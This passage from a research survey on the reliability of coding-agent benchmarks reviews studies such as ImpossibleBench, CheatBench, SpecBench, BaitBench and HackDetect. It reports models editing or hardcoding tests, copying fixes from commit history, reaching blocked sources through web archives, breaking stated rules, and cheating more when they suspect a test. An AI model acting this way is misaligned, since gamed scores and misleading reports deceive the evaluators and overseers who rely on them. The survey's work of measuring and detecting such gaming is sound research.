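A stricter way to settle such disputes is to produce a working solution that the tests reject. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) applies this rule to SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. Two AI systems had to back every suspected flaw with a patch and run the tests on it. Of 2,265 tasks, 1,091 (48%) had tests that rejected a patch which at least one system considered a reasonable fix, and both systems agreed on 963 of them. Running the tests proves that they reject a patch, but the AI systems still had to judge whether the patch was reasonable.

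### Whether a maintainer would accept the patch

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches that had passed the tests for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They decided whether they would merge it and, if not, gave the main reason.

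METR also mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would receive an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 points below the automated ones on average, compared with 35 points without it. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

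The comparison with human fixes is useful but imperfect. Maintainers may recognise a human fix that is already part of the project, which would make the baseline too high and the models look worse than they are. METR removed leftover debugging files and told maintainers to ignore missing tests, both of which favoured the models. On the other hand, the maintainers could not run the usual automatic checks.

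An earlier and much smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), had similar results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two other open-source projects and passed the human-written tests in 38% of runs. METR staff reviewed 15 of its submissions in detail, four of which had passed, and judged none of them ready to merge. They estimated that the four passing submissions needed an average of 26 minutes of further work, on tasks that had taken the original programmers 1.3 hours. The missing work was mostly tests, documentation and tidying up. METR cautioned against taking the exact numbers too seriously.

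The maintainers' standard for merging a patch is stricter than correctness. They rejected some patches for failing to fix the problem or for breaking other code, and these were incorrect in the sense used so far. They rejected others because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions, but such code can still work perfectly. They even rejected a third of the human fixes, which the projects had been using for years.

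But objections about style explain only part of the gap. METR also counted a patch as successful if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human fixes met that standard, but the models' scores were still only around half their automated scores. Some of the maintainers' objections also concerned core functionality, which fits the evidence from re-grading that the tests accept wrong patches.

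How much this matters depends on the danger being evaluated. An attacker's program has to work but doesn't need good documentation, so METR's gap should not be read as a false-acceptance rate in an evaluation of hacking. Code quality matters more to a claim that a model could do an engineer's job in an AI company, because other people and programs have to build on the model's code. Even then, METR does not claim that its result shows a limit on what the models can do. Each model had a single attempt with no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their code after a review, and METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the problems.

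METR converted its results into a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when tests graded its solutions and 8 minutes when maintainers did. Both numbers involve a good deal of extrapolation because most SWE-bench tasks fall within a narrow range of lengths. METR is confident that grading by tests gives a much longer horizon, but not that the horizon based on maintainers' judgments is growing more slowly.

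One of METR's findings seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but it is weak evidence against the much larger reviews that looked for false rejections directly. Maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue, fewer than expected if tests often reject correct work. METR did not choose these patches at random, and with so few issues, the true share with a valid patch could plausibly be as high as 19%. The maintainers were also deciding whether to merge the patches, so they may have rejected working ones for other reasons.

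### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Reviews find flaws late if models have already trained on the tasks and companies have advertised their scores. The *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, published by Zhu and colleagues in July 2025, is meant for people who are still building a benchmark or deciding whether to use one. Its three parts cover task validity and outcome validity, both defined earlier, and how openly the builders report the benchmark's weaknesses.

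Many of the checks are simple. Builders should keep agents away from the answers, clear out anything left over from previous tasks, and write a program that solves each task to prove it is solvable. They should also look for odd patterns in trial runs. If agents keep failing an easy task, it may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard tasks, there may be a shortcut. For benchmarks graded by tests, the checklist includes verifying the tests and measuring their quality, for example by coverage.

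Zhu and colleagues also ran experiments to measure the flaws they found when they applied the checklist to their ten benchmarks. Besides the τ-bench and WebArena problems described earlier, they found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without doing any of the work, because it had access to the tests. The tests in KernelBench, a benchmark of writing fast routines for graphics processors, varied the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout, and overstated the share of correct routines by about 31 points. In OSWorld, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks no longer worked because websites had changed, which lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 points.

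All ten benchmarks also fell short on reporting, and eight had unacknowledged weaknesses in their design. The researchers used the same checklist to revise CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on web applications.

The checklist would not have prevented all the problems that OpenAI later found. It uses coverage as a measure of test quality, although the mutation studies show that tests can run a line without checking its result. Its items on unit tests also don't include running the tests on several independently written correct solutions, which is the most direct way to catch a test like the one for pylint. Because each item earns one point, a benchmark with a single disastrous flaw can score better than one with several minor gaps, so the checklist works better as a list of questions than as a grade.

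### Audit trails and repaired benchmarks

In an article accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, Ganhotra proposes that anyone who publishes scores follow the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Publishers would report how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the builders did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. They would also give a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

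Developers already disclose some of this in footnotes. Ganhotra points out that when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it added a note about evidence of memorisation to the model's SWE-Bench Pro score, and that when Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, it said its screening had flagged some SWE-bench problems as possibly memorised. Both companies still reported the headline scores.

Basic details are often missing too. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) notes that the original SWE-bench paper does not specify a version of the benchmark or its grader. This can make scores hard to compare, since repairing SWE-bench's log reader alone changed the verdict on 143 accepted patches.

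Ganhotra would also apply the rule to companies' internal benchmarks. The GPT-5.5 announcement reported 73.1% on one called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for the previous model, but did not describe what the benchmark contains or how anyone checked it. Including internal benchmarks may be the most important part of the proposal for safety decisions, because OpenAI relied partly on internal evaluations when it said that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. But publishing a list of everything the hidden tests require would help developers train for those tests, and publishing details of a hacking evaluation could help attackers. A developer could instead show the complete record to outside evaluators and publish the error rates they find.

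*SWE-Bench Pro V2* is the most thorough attempt so far to repair one of the criticised benchmarks. Dan and colleagues had 23 engineers spend 404 hours judging the flaws that automated audits had reported. If the tests required something reasonable that the instructions left out, the engineers added it to the instructions. In one task, models reported an application's name as "Sample.app", as the instructions implied, but the test expected "Sample", so the engineers added an instruction to remove the ending. If the tests were flawed, the team usually dropped the task.

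A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then wrote a solution from the revised instructions. The team kept the revision only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This process provides an independently written correct solution, which most benchmarks lack, and catches mistakes that come from writing tests around one programmer's fix.

Models scored between 87.2% and 99.4% on the 642 remaining tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, so the tests can have rejected its correct solutions on at most 0.6% of tasks. The scores are high partly because of how the team chose the tasks. One of its audits looked for flaws in tasks that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 had failed, and repairing or dropping the flawed ones raises those two models' scores. But Kimi K3, which was not used in that audit, scored 97.5%.

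False acceptance is still the larger uncertainty. Dan and colleagues found insufficient tests to be the main flaw in only 34 of the original 731 tasks. One of these asked the model to add a cache, which stores recent results so that a program doesn't have to repeat work, but a version that never stored anything still passed the tests. The engineers removed 33 of the 34 tasks and added one check to the other, but did not write new tests for the rest of the benchmark. They searched for unchecked behaviour mainly with an AI agent that read the instructions, tests and reference solution without running any code, so they could easily have missed gaps like those that *SWE-ABS* exposed by testing wrong patches.

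## Experiments that give models a chance to cheat

Expert reviews and stronger tests find the weak points in a grader, but they don't show how readily a model will exploit them. Ordinary scores don't show it either, because a pass looks the same whether the model did the work or exploited the grader. Some researchers therefore build tasks where they know in advance roughly what an honest model would score. If no honest solution can pass, for example, a score of 40% measures how often the model gamed the tests.

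### Tests that contradict the task

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) used a language model to alter the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradict the written description. A "one-off" change replaces one expected answer with a wrong one, such as 5 where the function should return 4. A "conflicting" change keeps the correct test and adds a second one that requires a different answer for the same input. The researchers instructed models to follow the description and, if they found a flawed test, to stop and explain the flaw, so a model that passes has broken its instructions.

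One task set has 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest exercises, and the other has 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Both sets come in a one-off and a conflicting version. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers ran the altered tests on the reference solution and on the unchanged code, and dropped any alteration that let either one pass. They could not do this check for LiveCodeBench because they had no reference solutions. Unlike in SWE-bench itself, models could read and edit the tests. They could also submit up to ten times, and after each failed submission they were shown which tests had failed.

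GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. On the conflicting version, GPT-5 passed 54%, Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems, which each fit in a single file.

Some of the one-off passes may come from honest confusion. Real SWE-bench tests often require details that the description leaves out, so a model could mistake a strange expected value for another unstated requirement. That explanation is much less plausible when the tests require two different answers to the same question. This might explain why GPT-5 passed fewer of the conflicting tasks than the one-off tasks, although o3 passed more of them.

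Pass rates on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. Zhong and colleagues tried four versions, all of which forbade editing the tests. The loosest also told the model to pass every test, while the strictest told it to stop if a test was flawed and not to force the code to pass. With stricter wording, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 92% to 1% and o3's from more than 85% to 33%, while their scores on the original problems did not change significantly. But the loosest version asks for a correct function that passes all the tests, which is impossible, so passing under those instructions is poor evidence of deliberate cheating. On the SWE-bench tasks, where the main results already used strict wording, a looser version raised GPT-5's pass rate only from 54% to 66%.

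Letting models end a task by asking for human help reduced cheating even more for some of them. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's changed much less.

Hiding the tests reduced the cheating rate almost to zero, but models then solved fewer of the original tasks. Read-only access to the tests restored their scores on those tasks and stopped the simplest kind of cheating, changing the tests. It did not stop models from writing code that recognises a test and returns the expected result. SWE-bench normally hides its tests, so GPT-5's 76% cheating rate does not mean that a similar share of its ordinary SWE-bench passes came from cheating. The result is more relevant to evaluations in which an agent can see or run the scoring software.

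### Later models on similar tests

All the models that Zhong and colleagues tested date from 2025, so their rates are now mainly of historical interest. Anthropic runs its own test with impossible coding tasks. Anthropic (2025) included it in its report on Claude Opus 4, but later corrected the figures. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of a more recent Anthropic report, gives hacking rates of 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 37.5% for Claude Mythos Preview. With a prompt that discouraged such hacks, the rates were 37.5% and 20.0%. Anthropic's tasks differ from those in *ImpossibleBench*, so these rates show an improvement from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, but not whether models have improved since GPT-5.

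In a broader experiment from September 2026, *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine current agents on ten kinds of work, including coding, mathematics and writing. In most tasks, the setting makes clear that the agent should do its own work, but a clue in its files leads to something it should not use, such as another candidate's answer. Overall scores ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7.

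Results on the coding tasks, where cheating meant looking for the existing fix in the project's history, differed from the average. GPT-6 Astra never looked for the fix, although its overall cheating score was 47%, and neither did Opus 5.5. Kimi K3 looked for it on 53% of the tasks and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 68%. A low cheating rate on one kind of task is evidently weak evidence of a low rate on another.

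### The gap between visible and held-out tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 tasks that an agent can complete honestly, unlike impossible tasks, in which a model can only fail or cheat. It measures how well an agent's success on visible tests carries over to hidden ones. For each task, the agent must write a complete program that follows a written specification. The smallest program is a reader for the JSON data format, with about 1,500 lines in its reference solution, and the largest is an operating-system kernel, with about 110,000.

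The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the held-out tests combine the same features. For a database, one visible test joins two tables, another groups rows and a third filters the groups. A held-out test does all of this in a single query. The specification warns that people will use the program in such ways, so a correct program should pass both sets. Zhao and colleagues define the gap as

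gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

One database agent wrote separate code for each feature and passed all the visible tests. But its grouping code could not find columns that came from a join, and the agent passed only 35% of the held-out tests.

Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, so those scores barely distinguished good programs from bad ones. The gaps distinguished them much better. The 90th-percentile gap, which 90% of runs stayed at or below, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000 lines. However, length explains only about a fifth of the variation around this trend.

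Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, and found that stronger models had smaller gaps. Weaker models did about as well as stronger ones on the visible tests but much worse on the held-out ones. Even the strongest models had gaps. Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 had average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points, depending on how the surrounding software chose which version of the program to improve.

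The researchers call any positive gap reward hacking, which seems too broad, because a test that combines features is harder for any imperfect program. If a program handles each feature correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will pass 95% of the tests that use one feature, but only 0.95^4, or 81%, of those that use four. This program would have a gap of 14 percentage points without any cheating, while one that fails every test would have a gap of zero.

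One case in the SpecBench paper is a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision and that nobody had tuned to the benchmark. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs that a compiler should reject. The tests used during its development contained only valid programs, so the developers had no warning of the fault. The gap between the two scores is better understood as the amount by which visible tests overstate a program's quality, whatever the cause. Evaluators need this number to judge what a model can do, but it doesn't show whether the model cheated.

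Showing agents more of the tests does not reliably narrow the gap. When Zhao and colleagues showed agents some tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler task. Agents seem to need both an indication that the combinations matter and the skill to make them work.

### Optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks

An agent doing automated AI research may likewise report a better model when it has only exploited a flaw in the data. In *BaitBench*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted such flaws in three small machine-learning tasks. The agent trains a model on one table of data and tries to get the best score on a public test set. The researchers then score its solution on a held-out set without the flaw.

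In one task, records from the same source, such as a single user or device, appear in both the training data and the public test set, so the agent can look up a typical value for that source instead of predicting it. In another, the public test set contains near-copies of training records. In the third, the agent has to predict coin flips. An agent that doesn't cheat can expect 50% accuracy and should report that there is nothing to learn.

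Seven agents attempted the tasks, and two AI judges decided whether each final solution amounted to reward hacking. Across all runs, 57.1% of their verdicts were yes. In half the runs, the instructions included a validity rule warning against overlapping sources, duplicates and similar shortcuts.

| Agent | Without validity rule | With validity rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
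| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All agents | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The rule reduced the overall rate by about six points, and GPT-5.4 accounted for most of that drop. Kimi's rate is low partly because it logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the runs where it logged some, its rate was 46.8%.

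Prasad and colleagues also asked agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they recorded it. Reward hacking occurred in 40 of 71 runs with this reflection (56.3%) and 35 of 63 without it (55.6%). The samples are small, but an earlier study included with Zhao and colleagues' *SpecBench* also found reflection unreliable. In that study, agents trying to speed up code for graphics processors often improved their results on a narrow speed test without improving real workloads. Asking them to review their own progress reduced this from 78.5% of cases to about 60% under two settings and had no effect under two others. On a second set of problems, one of the two settings that had helped instead increased the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

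The 57.1% figure calls for some caution because the judges were instructed to count a solution as reward hacking even if ordinary optimisation had led the agent to fit the public test set too closely. Without the validity rule, agents also had little reason to avoid some of the shortcuts. For example, using a customer's past values to predict future ones is normal practice if the same customers will come back, and nobody had told the agents that the held-out set would contain only new sources. With the rule, the same choice goes against an explicit warning, so the 54.0% figure is stronger evidence of misconduct.

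The judges may have been too lenient on the coin-flip task. Agents often read the answers in the public test set to choose between models, although their instructions forbade this. The judges counted it as reward hacking only if it shaped the final solution, and they found reward hacking in just 16.3% of cases.

### Whether stronger models game more

Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally passed more impossible tasks, but Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models. Both findings can be right, because ability plays a different role in each experiment.

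An agent passes an impossible task only if it is willing to cheat and good enough to succeed. Suppose a weak model tries to cheat on 60% of tasks and succeeds in 30% of those attempts, so it passes 18% of the tasks. A stronger model that tries on only 40% but succeeds in 90% of its attempts passes 36%, so it looks twice as dishonest although it tries to cheat less often. SpecBench tasks, by contrast, can be solved honestly, and a stronger model is more likely to do so. Its gap would therefore shrink even if it were just as willing to cheat.

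Phan and colleagues also count unsuccessful attempts, which removes part of this effect. They compared two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with three newer ones on four non-coding tasks. The older models found fewer of the planted clues and acted on fewer of the ones they found. The first difference could be due to skill, but the second suggests that the newer models were more willing to cheat on these tasks.

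Even so, a model's capability does not determine how much it cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 is among the strongest models available and had the lowest overall score in CheatBench. In ImpossibleBench, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 cheated less than the older and weaker Sonnet 3.7. Developers can apparently train models to cheat less while making them more capable, but greater capability alone does not reduce cheating.

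A dangerous-capability evaluation needs to show whether a model can do a task without cheating. Tasks just beyond the model's ability resemble the impossible ones, and cheating on them would make it look as if the model had crossed a threshold. But in ImpossibleBench, models cheated more often on the impossible versions of easy SWE-bench tasks than on those of hard ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest this is because an agent must spend longer understanding the code in a hard task, even to take a shortcut.

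### Breaking a rule and fitting the tests too closely

A program can pass the visible tests and still be wrong, either because the model that wrote it knowingly evaded the task or because the model built only what the tests checked. The second problem is called *overfitting*. The database agent that wrote separate code for each feature is an example, and Zhao and colleagues do not consider its behaviour deliberate.

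On SpecBench's C compiler task, OpenAI's Codex stored the expected results of the visible tests instead of writing a compiler. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software that managed the run kept the fake because it had the higher visible score, so the selection method was partly responsible. Such deliberate exploits were rare in SpecBench. Most of the gap between visible and held-out scores came from features that didn't work together and from neglected unusual cases.

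Transcripts sometimes make it clear that a model cheated knowingly. In one impossible Django task, GPT-5 recognised that the tests contradicted each other and wrote that it would submit its correct solution without modifying the tests. After five failed submissions, it wrote code whose only purpose was to satisfy both tests. Phan and colleagues describe a clearer case, in which Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein. It wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submitted designs, then opened them in its next action.

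Other cases are ambiguous. Claude Sonnet 3.7 disobeyed its instructions by changing a faulty test but reported the change in its summary. Phan and colleagues object to impossible tasks partly because a model may think the assignment is broken and try to repair it. In another case, Claude Opus 4.1 reversed a correct fix after a test failed and explained that it was preserving compatibility with older software. An AI judge accepted the explanation, and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had misunderstood the task or invented an excuse. AI judges caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks.

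Prasad and colleagues used another AI judge to look for signs that agents were aware of the shortcut in runs that both main judges had called reward hacking. For six of the seven agents, it found such signs in 88–100% of these runs. But an agent can recognise a shortcut without recognising that it is wrong. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its runs and questioned its validity in only 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7% of its runs, which is much better evidence that it knew it was doing something wrong.

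The distinction between deliberate cheating and honest mistakes hardly matters for correcting a capability score, since the grader has accepted a wrong program either way, but it matters more for choosing a remedy. A clear prohibition may reduce deliberate cheating, as strict instructions did with GPT-5, but it won't stop a model from submitting a wrong program by mistake. Held-out tests catch overfitting and crude tricks, but a copied correct answer will pass any fair test. *ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, shows that copying can be common. In one experiment, models had internet access and were told not to cheat. Nine AI judges, deciding by majority vote, still flagged 20–36% of the tasks attempted by the three stronger models, mostly for looking up the source code.

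### From planted opportunities to real evaluations

Experiments that put a shortcut in every task measure how often a model takes one, but not how often real evaluations contain one. Estimating how much gaming inflates a score requires both numbers. If a model takes half of the available shortcuts, gaming can add at most 2 percentage points when 4% of an evaluation's tasks contain one, and at most 20 when 40% do. Planted shortcuts may also be easier to notice or more tempting than accidental ones.

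Cheating rates also depend heavily on the prompt and the software used to run the model. Phan and colleagues repeated someone else's chess experiment, in which agents could reach a chess engine during the game and using it counted as cheating. They thought the original prompt left unclear whether such help was allowed. When they changed one sentence to ask for a test of the agent's ability against "other players" instead of the best chess programs, GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90% to 15%. In their own benchmark, Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42% of cases on average with its developer's software and 97% with a general-purpose scaffold. An evaluator therefore can't subtract a rate in one of these papers from a score obtained with different prompts and software.

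Models may also behave differently if they suspect a test. Phan and colleagues searched for episodes in which an agent said it suspected a test of its honesty. Agents cheated in 74.6% of those episodes, compared with 62.3% of the rest. This is some evidence against the idea that suspicion makes agents cheat less, but agents are more likely to suspect a test after finding the opportunity to cheat, which they must also find before they can use it. Agents may have suspected a test in other episodes without saying so.

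The effect of reminders is hard to interpret for the same reason. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompt reduced GPT-6 Astra's overall score in CheatBench from 47% to 3% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 46% to 13%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash still scored 59%. Astra may have just obeyed the instruction. But Phan and colleagues point out that an explicit ban is also a sign that someone may be checking, and their experiment cannot separate the two explanations. To separate them, researchers would have to keep the ban and vary only the signs that the task is a test.

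## What records of coding benchmark runs show

The benchmarks in everyday use can contain accidental shortcuts, though not planted ones. Researchers examine the *transcripts* of ordinary runs, the full records of what a model wrote and did, to find out how often models use these shortcuts and how much the shortcuts raise scores.

### What a transcript adds to a score

A transcript can show where a passing patch came from, for example that the model copied the project's own later fix. Transcripts also show searches for the answer that never affected a score. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, three large open-source projects. The environment had no internet access and no trace of the fixes. Nearly every model still looked for the answer, mostly on the hardest tasks, and some did so while recognising that they were in a benchmark. Gui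 picked tasks hard enough to provoke this behaviour, so it is probably rarer on ordinary ones.

An agent's search for the answer doesn't prove that its score is wrong. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask for evidence of three things: that the benchmark exposed a shortcut, that the agent used it, and that the grader gave credit for the result. In one of their cases, the agent could have read the expected results of a database task in its environment, but it ignored them and wrote a real solution, so its score is still valid. In another, an agent read a book chapter that it had to summarise, then stopped without writing anything, and the benchmark gave it full marks. That score is wrong even though the agent exploited nothing, so Shao and colleagues don't require evidence that the agent used a shortcut when the fault lies entirely in the grader.

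### How HackDetect reaches a verdict

Shao and colleagues built these requirements into a method called HackDetect, which they released in July 2026. It works on saved runs without repeating them. For each run, it needs the task description with its scoring rule, the transcript, the submitted work and the grader's output.

HackDetect first works out from the description what the agent had to do, which resources it could use and what should have stayed hidden. It then searches the transcript for events that might matter, such as a read of a private file. This search is designed to pick up too many events rather than too few, because a missed event never reaches the next step.

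A language model, GPT-5.5 in most of the study, then judges one event at a time. It can open more of the saved files for context, but it cannot run code, go online or re-score the work. The model must give a verdict on each of the three links and cite the exact lines that support it. HackDetect rejects a verdict if a cited line does not exist. It also checks the verdict against the transcript, the submission and the grader's output, so a high score alone never counts as proof.

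In one task from AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering tasks, the agent had to find a *sorting network*, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of 16 values in order, with as few comparisons as possible. The task's metadata mentioned a known network with 60 comparisons, which anyone can look up. The agent submitted that network, and the transcript contains no search for one. The grader gave it the full reward of 1.0. HackDetect concluded that the score reflects the recovery of a published answer, not skill at searching for networks.

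The conclusion about the score seems right, and an evaluator can reject the score without deciding whether the agent cheated. The transcript does not show where the agent got the network, and the agent may have remembered it from training. Gui counts such recall as honest work, and Shao and colleagues themselves put three answers from memory in a separate category when they labelled another benchmark by hand.

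To measure how much a shortcut was worth, Shao and colleagues compare two scores on the same task:

G = score with the shortcut − score without it

For the missing chapter summary, G is 1 − 0 = 1. The score without the shortcut has to come from another source, such as a rerun after a repair or a comparable run that did not use the shortcut. Without that score, HackDetect can report that a shortcut earned credit but not how much.

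### How often shortcuts earned credit

The team applied HackDetect to 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks. The two highest rates, which measure different things, were 67.0% for Frontier Science, a set of research questions, and 66.7% for AutoLab.

On Frontier Science, 331 of 494 passing runs by GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 received credit through a shortcut, nearly always because the agent had found the paper behind the question and copied from it. That is 67% of passing runs and 34% of all 960 attempts. On AutoLab, a shortcut was available in 24 of the 36 tasks (66.7%), but the agent did the work honestly on several of those, so this figure is not a rate of cheating.

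The coding benchmarks had lower rates of credited shortcuts. HackDetect found them in 23 of 106 SWE-bench Verified runs and 14 of 130 SWE-Bench Pro runs. The team had already picked out all 236 runs as suspicious, so the rates among the benchmarks' runs as a whole were probably even lower. Four of the five sets in which HackDetect found no credited shortcuts came from the team's internal benchmarks.

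To check HackDetect, the AI judge, the researchers labelled 53 Frontier Science runs by hand. Of the 31 runs that HackDetect flagged, 29 had copied from the source, a precision of 0.94. But it found only 29 of the 38 that had copied, a recall of 0.76. If these error rates held for all 494 passing runs, correcting for them with the Rogan-Gladen formula would raise the estimated share that copied from 67% to about 85%. This estimate is rough because only 15 of the labelled runs had not copied. HackDetect also agreed with human reviewers on all 21 runs from MLS-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research, including runs in which an agent read a hidden file but did not use it. Neither check covered repairs to existing software, so the judge's accuracy on SWE-bench is unknown.

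Shao and colleagues could calculate G in only five cases, where it ranged from 0.45 to 1.00:

| Case | G | Where the comparison came from |
|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench, missing summary | 1.00 | Re-scoring after a check that the submission was valid |
| EdgeBench, flaw in the grading software | 0.86 | Scores published by EdgeBench's own team |
| EdgeBench, answers inferred from feedback | 0.84 | Scores published by EdgeBench's own team |
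| Cause-and-effect task with a predictable data order | 0.62 | A demonstration that Shao and colleagues built |
| Frontier Science, copying from the source paper | 0.45 | Runs on the same tasks that did not copy |

In each of these cases, a shortcut was known to work and someone had a second score to compare. The cases show how misleading a single result can be, but they don't represent averages for a benchmark, and none comes from the SWE-bench family.

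Shortcuts are also far more widely available than these rates of use suggest. *BenchJack* (May 2026) audited ten agent benchmarks and found that all ten could award credit for work an agent had not done, nine of them on almost every task.

### Fixes left in a project's history

The best-documented shortcut in coding benchmarks is a fix left in a project's *commit history*, the record of every saved version of its code. Restoring the code to its state before the fix does not delete the later versions, so the fix stays in the agent's environment unless the benchmark's builders remove those versions.

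SWE-bench had this flaw. A member of its team called it "a classic bug" on the discussion site Hacker News and explained that the code meant to hide the later history had not been enough. Another member thought it had gone unnoticed partly because only recent models seemed to exploit it.

The flaw inflated the score of IQuest-Coder-V1, an open-source coding model. Its developer first reported 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, using an outdated version of the environment. The developer then repeated the test in the official environment and corrected the score to 76.2%, according to AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*. A Hacker News thread recounts that outsiders had spotted the problem. They could do so because the developer had published its transcripts, not just its score.

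SWE-Bench Pro had the same flaw. ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) reported in May that, according to the company Datacurve, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had read the fix from the history in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed, while most models had not. Datacurve stood to benefit from the finding because it makes DeepSWE, which replaced SWE-Bench Pro in Artificial Analysis's rankings in June.

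Shao and colleagues also found shortcuts that received credit in 5 of 111 DeepSWE runs, which they had not chosen for looking suspicious. Version 2.1 of the index includes neither benchmark, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*.

Poolside, a company that develops coding models, discovered the flaw through its own results. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) reports that the SWE-Bench Pro score of a version of Poolside's model Laguna M.1 jumped by 20% over a weekend of training. The new score of about 64% would have topped the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. The team became suspicious because the model's scores on other benchmarks had not jumped in the same way. The transcripts showed the model taking fixes from the history.

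After Poolside removed the later history, agents looked for the project on GitHub. When Poolside blocked GitHub, they tried web archives and sites that distribute software packages, sometimes without success.

Poolside repaired the environments of all four coding benchmarks it used for its published scores. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that an AI judge then examined every run, that people also reviewed the results, and that they found no significant cheating. Laguna M.1 scored 49.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, well below 64%, but the two scores come from different versions of the model, so the difference does not measure the inflation. Poolside gives no error rates for the judge, which it built to recognise only the kinds of cheating Poolside had already seen.

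### Scores after closing the internet

Reruns give a better estimate of inflation because they test the same model with and without the shortcut. The most detailed reruns come from Cursor, which sells a coding tool and a model called Composer. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor ran models on SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, in the standard environment and again in a restricted one. The restricted version had no commit history, and agents could reach only approved sites for installing packages.

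| Benchmark | Model | Standard | Restricted | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 (extra-high effort) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 Max | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

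Opus 4.6 also lost less than a point on SWE-Bench Pro. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.6 by about 15 points in the standard environment but by only 6 in the restricted one. More than half of the apparent improvement came from access to the history and the internet.

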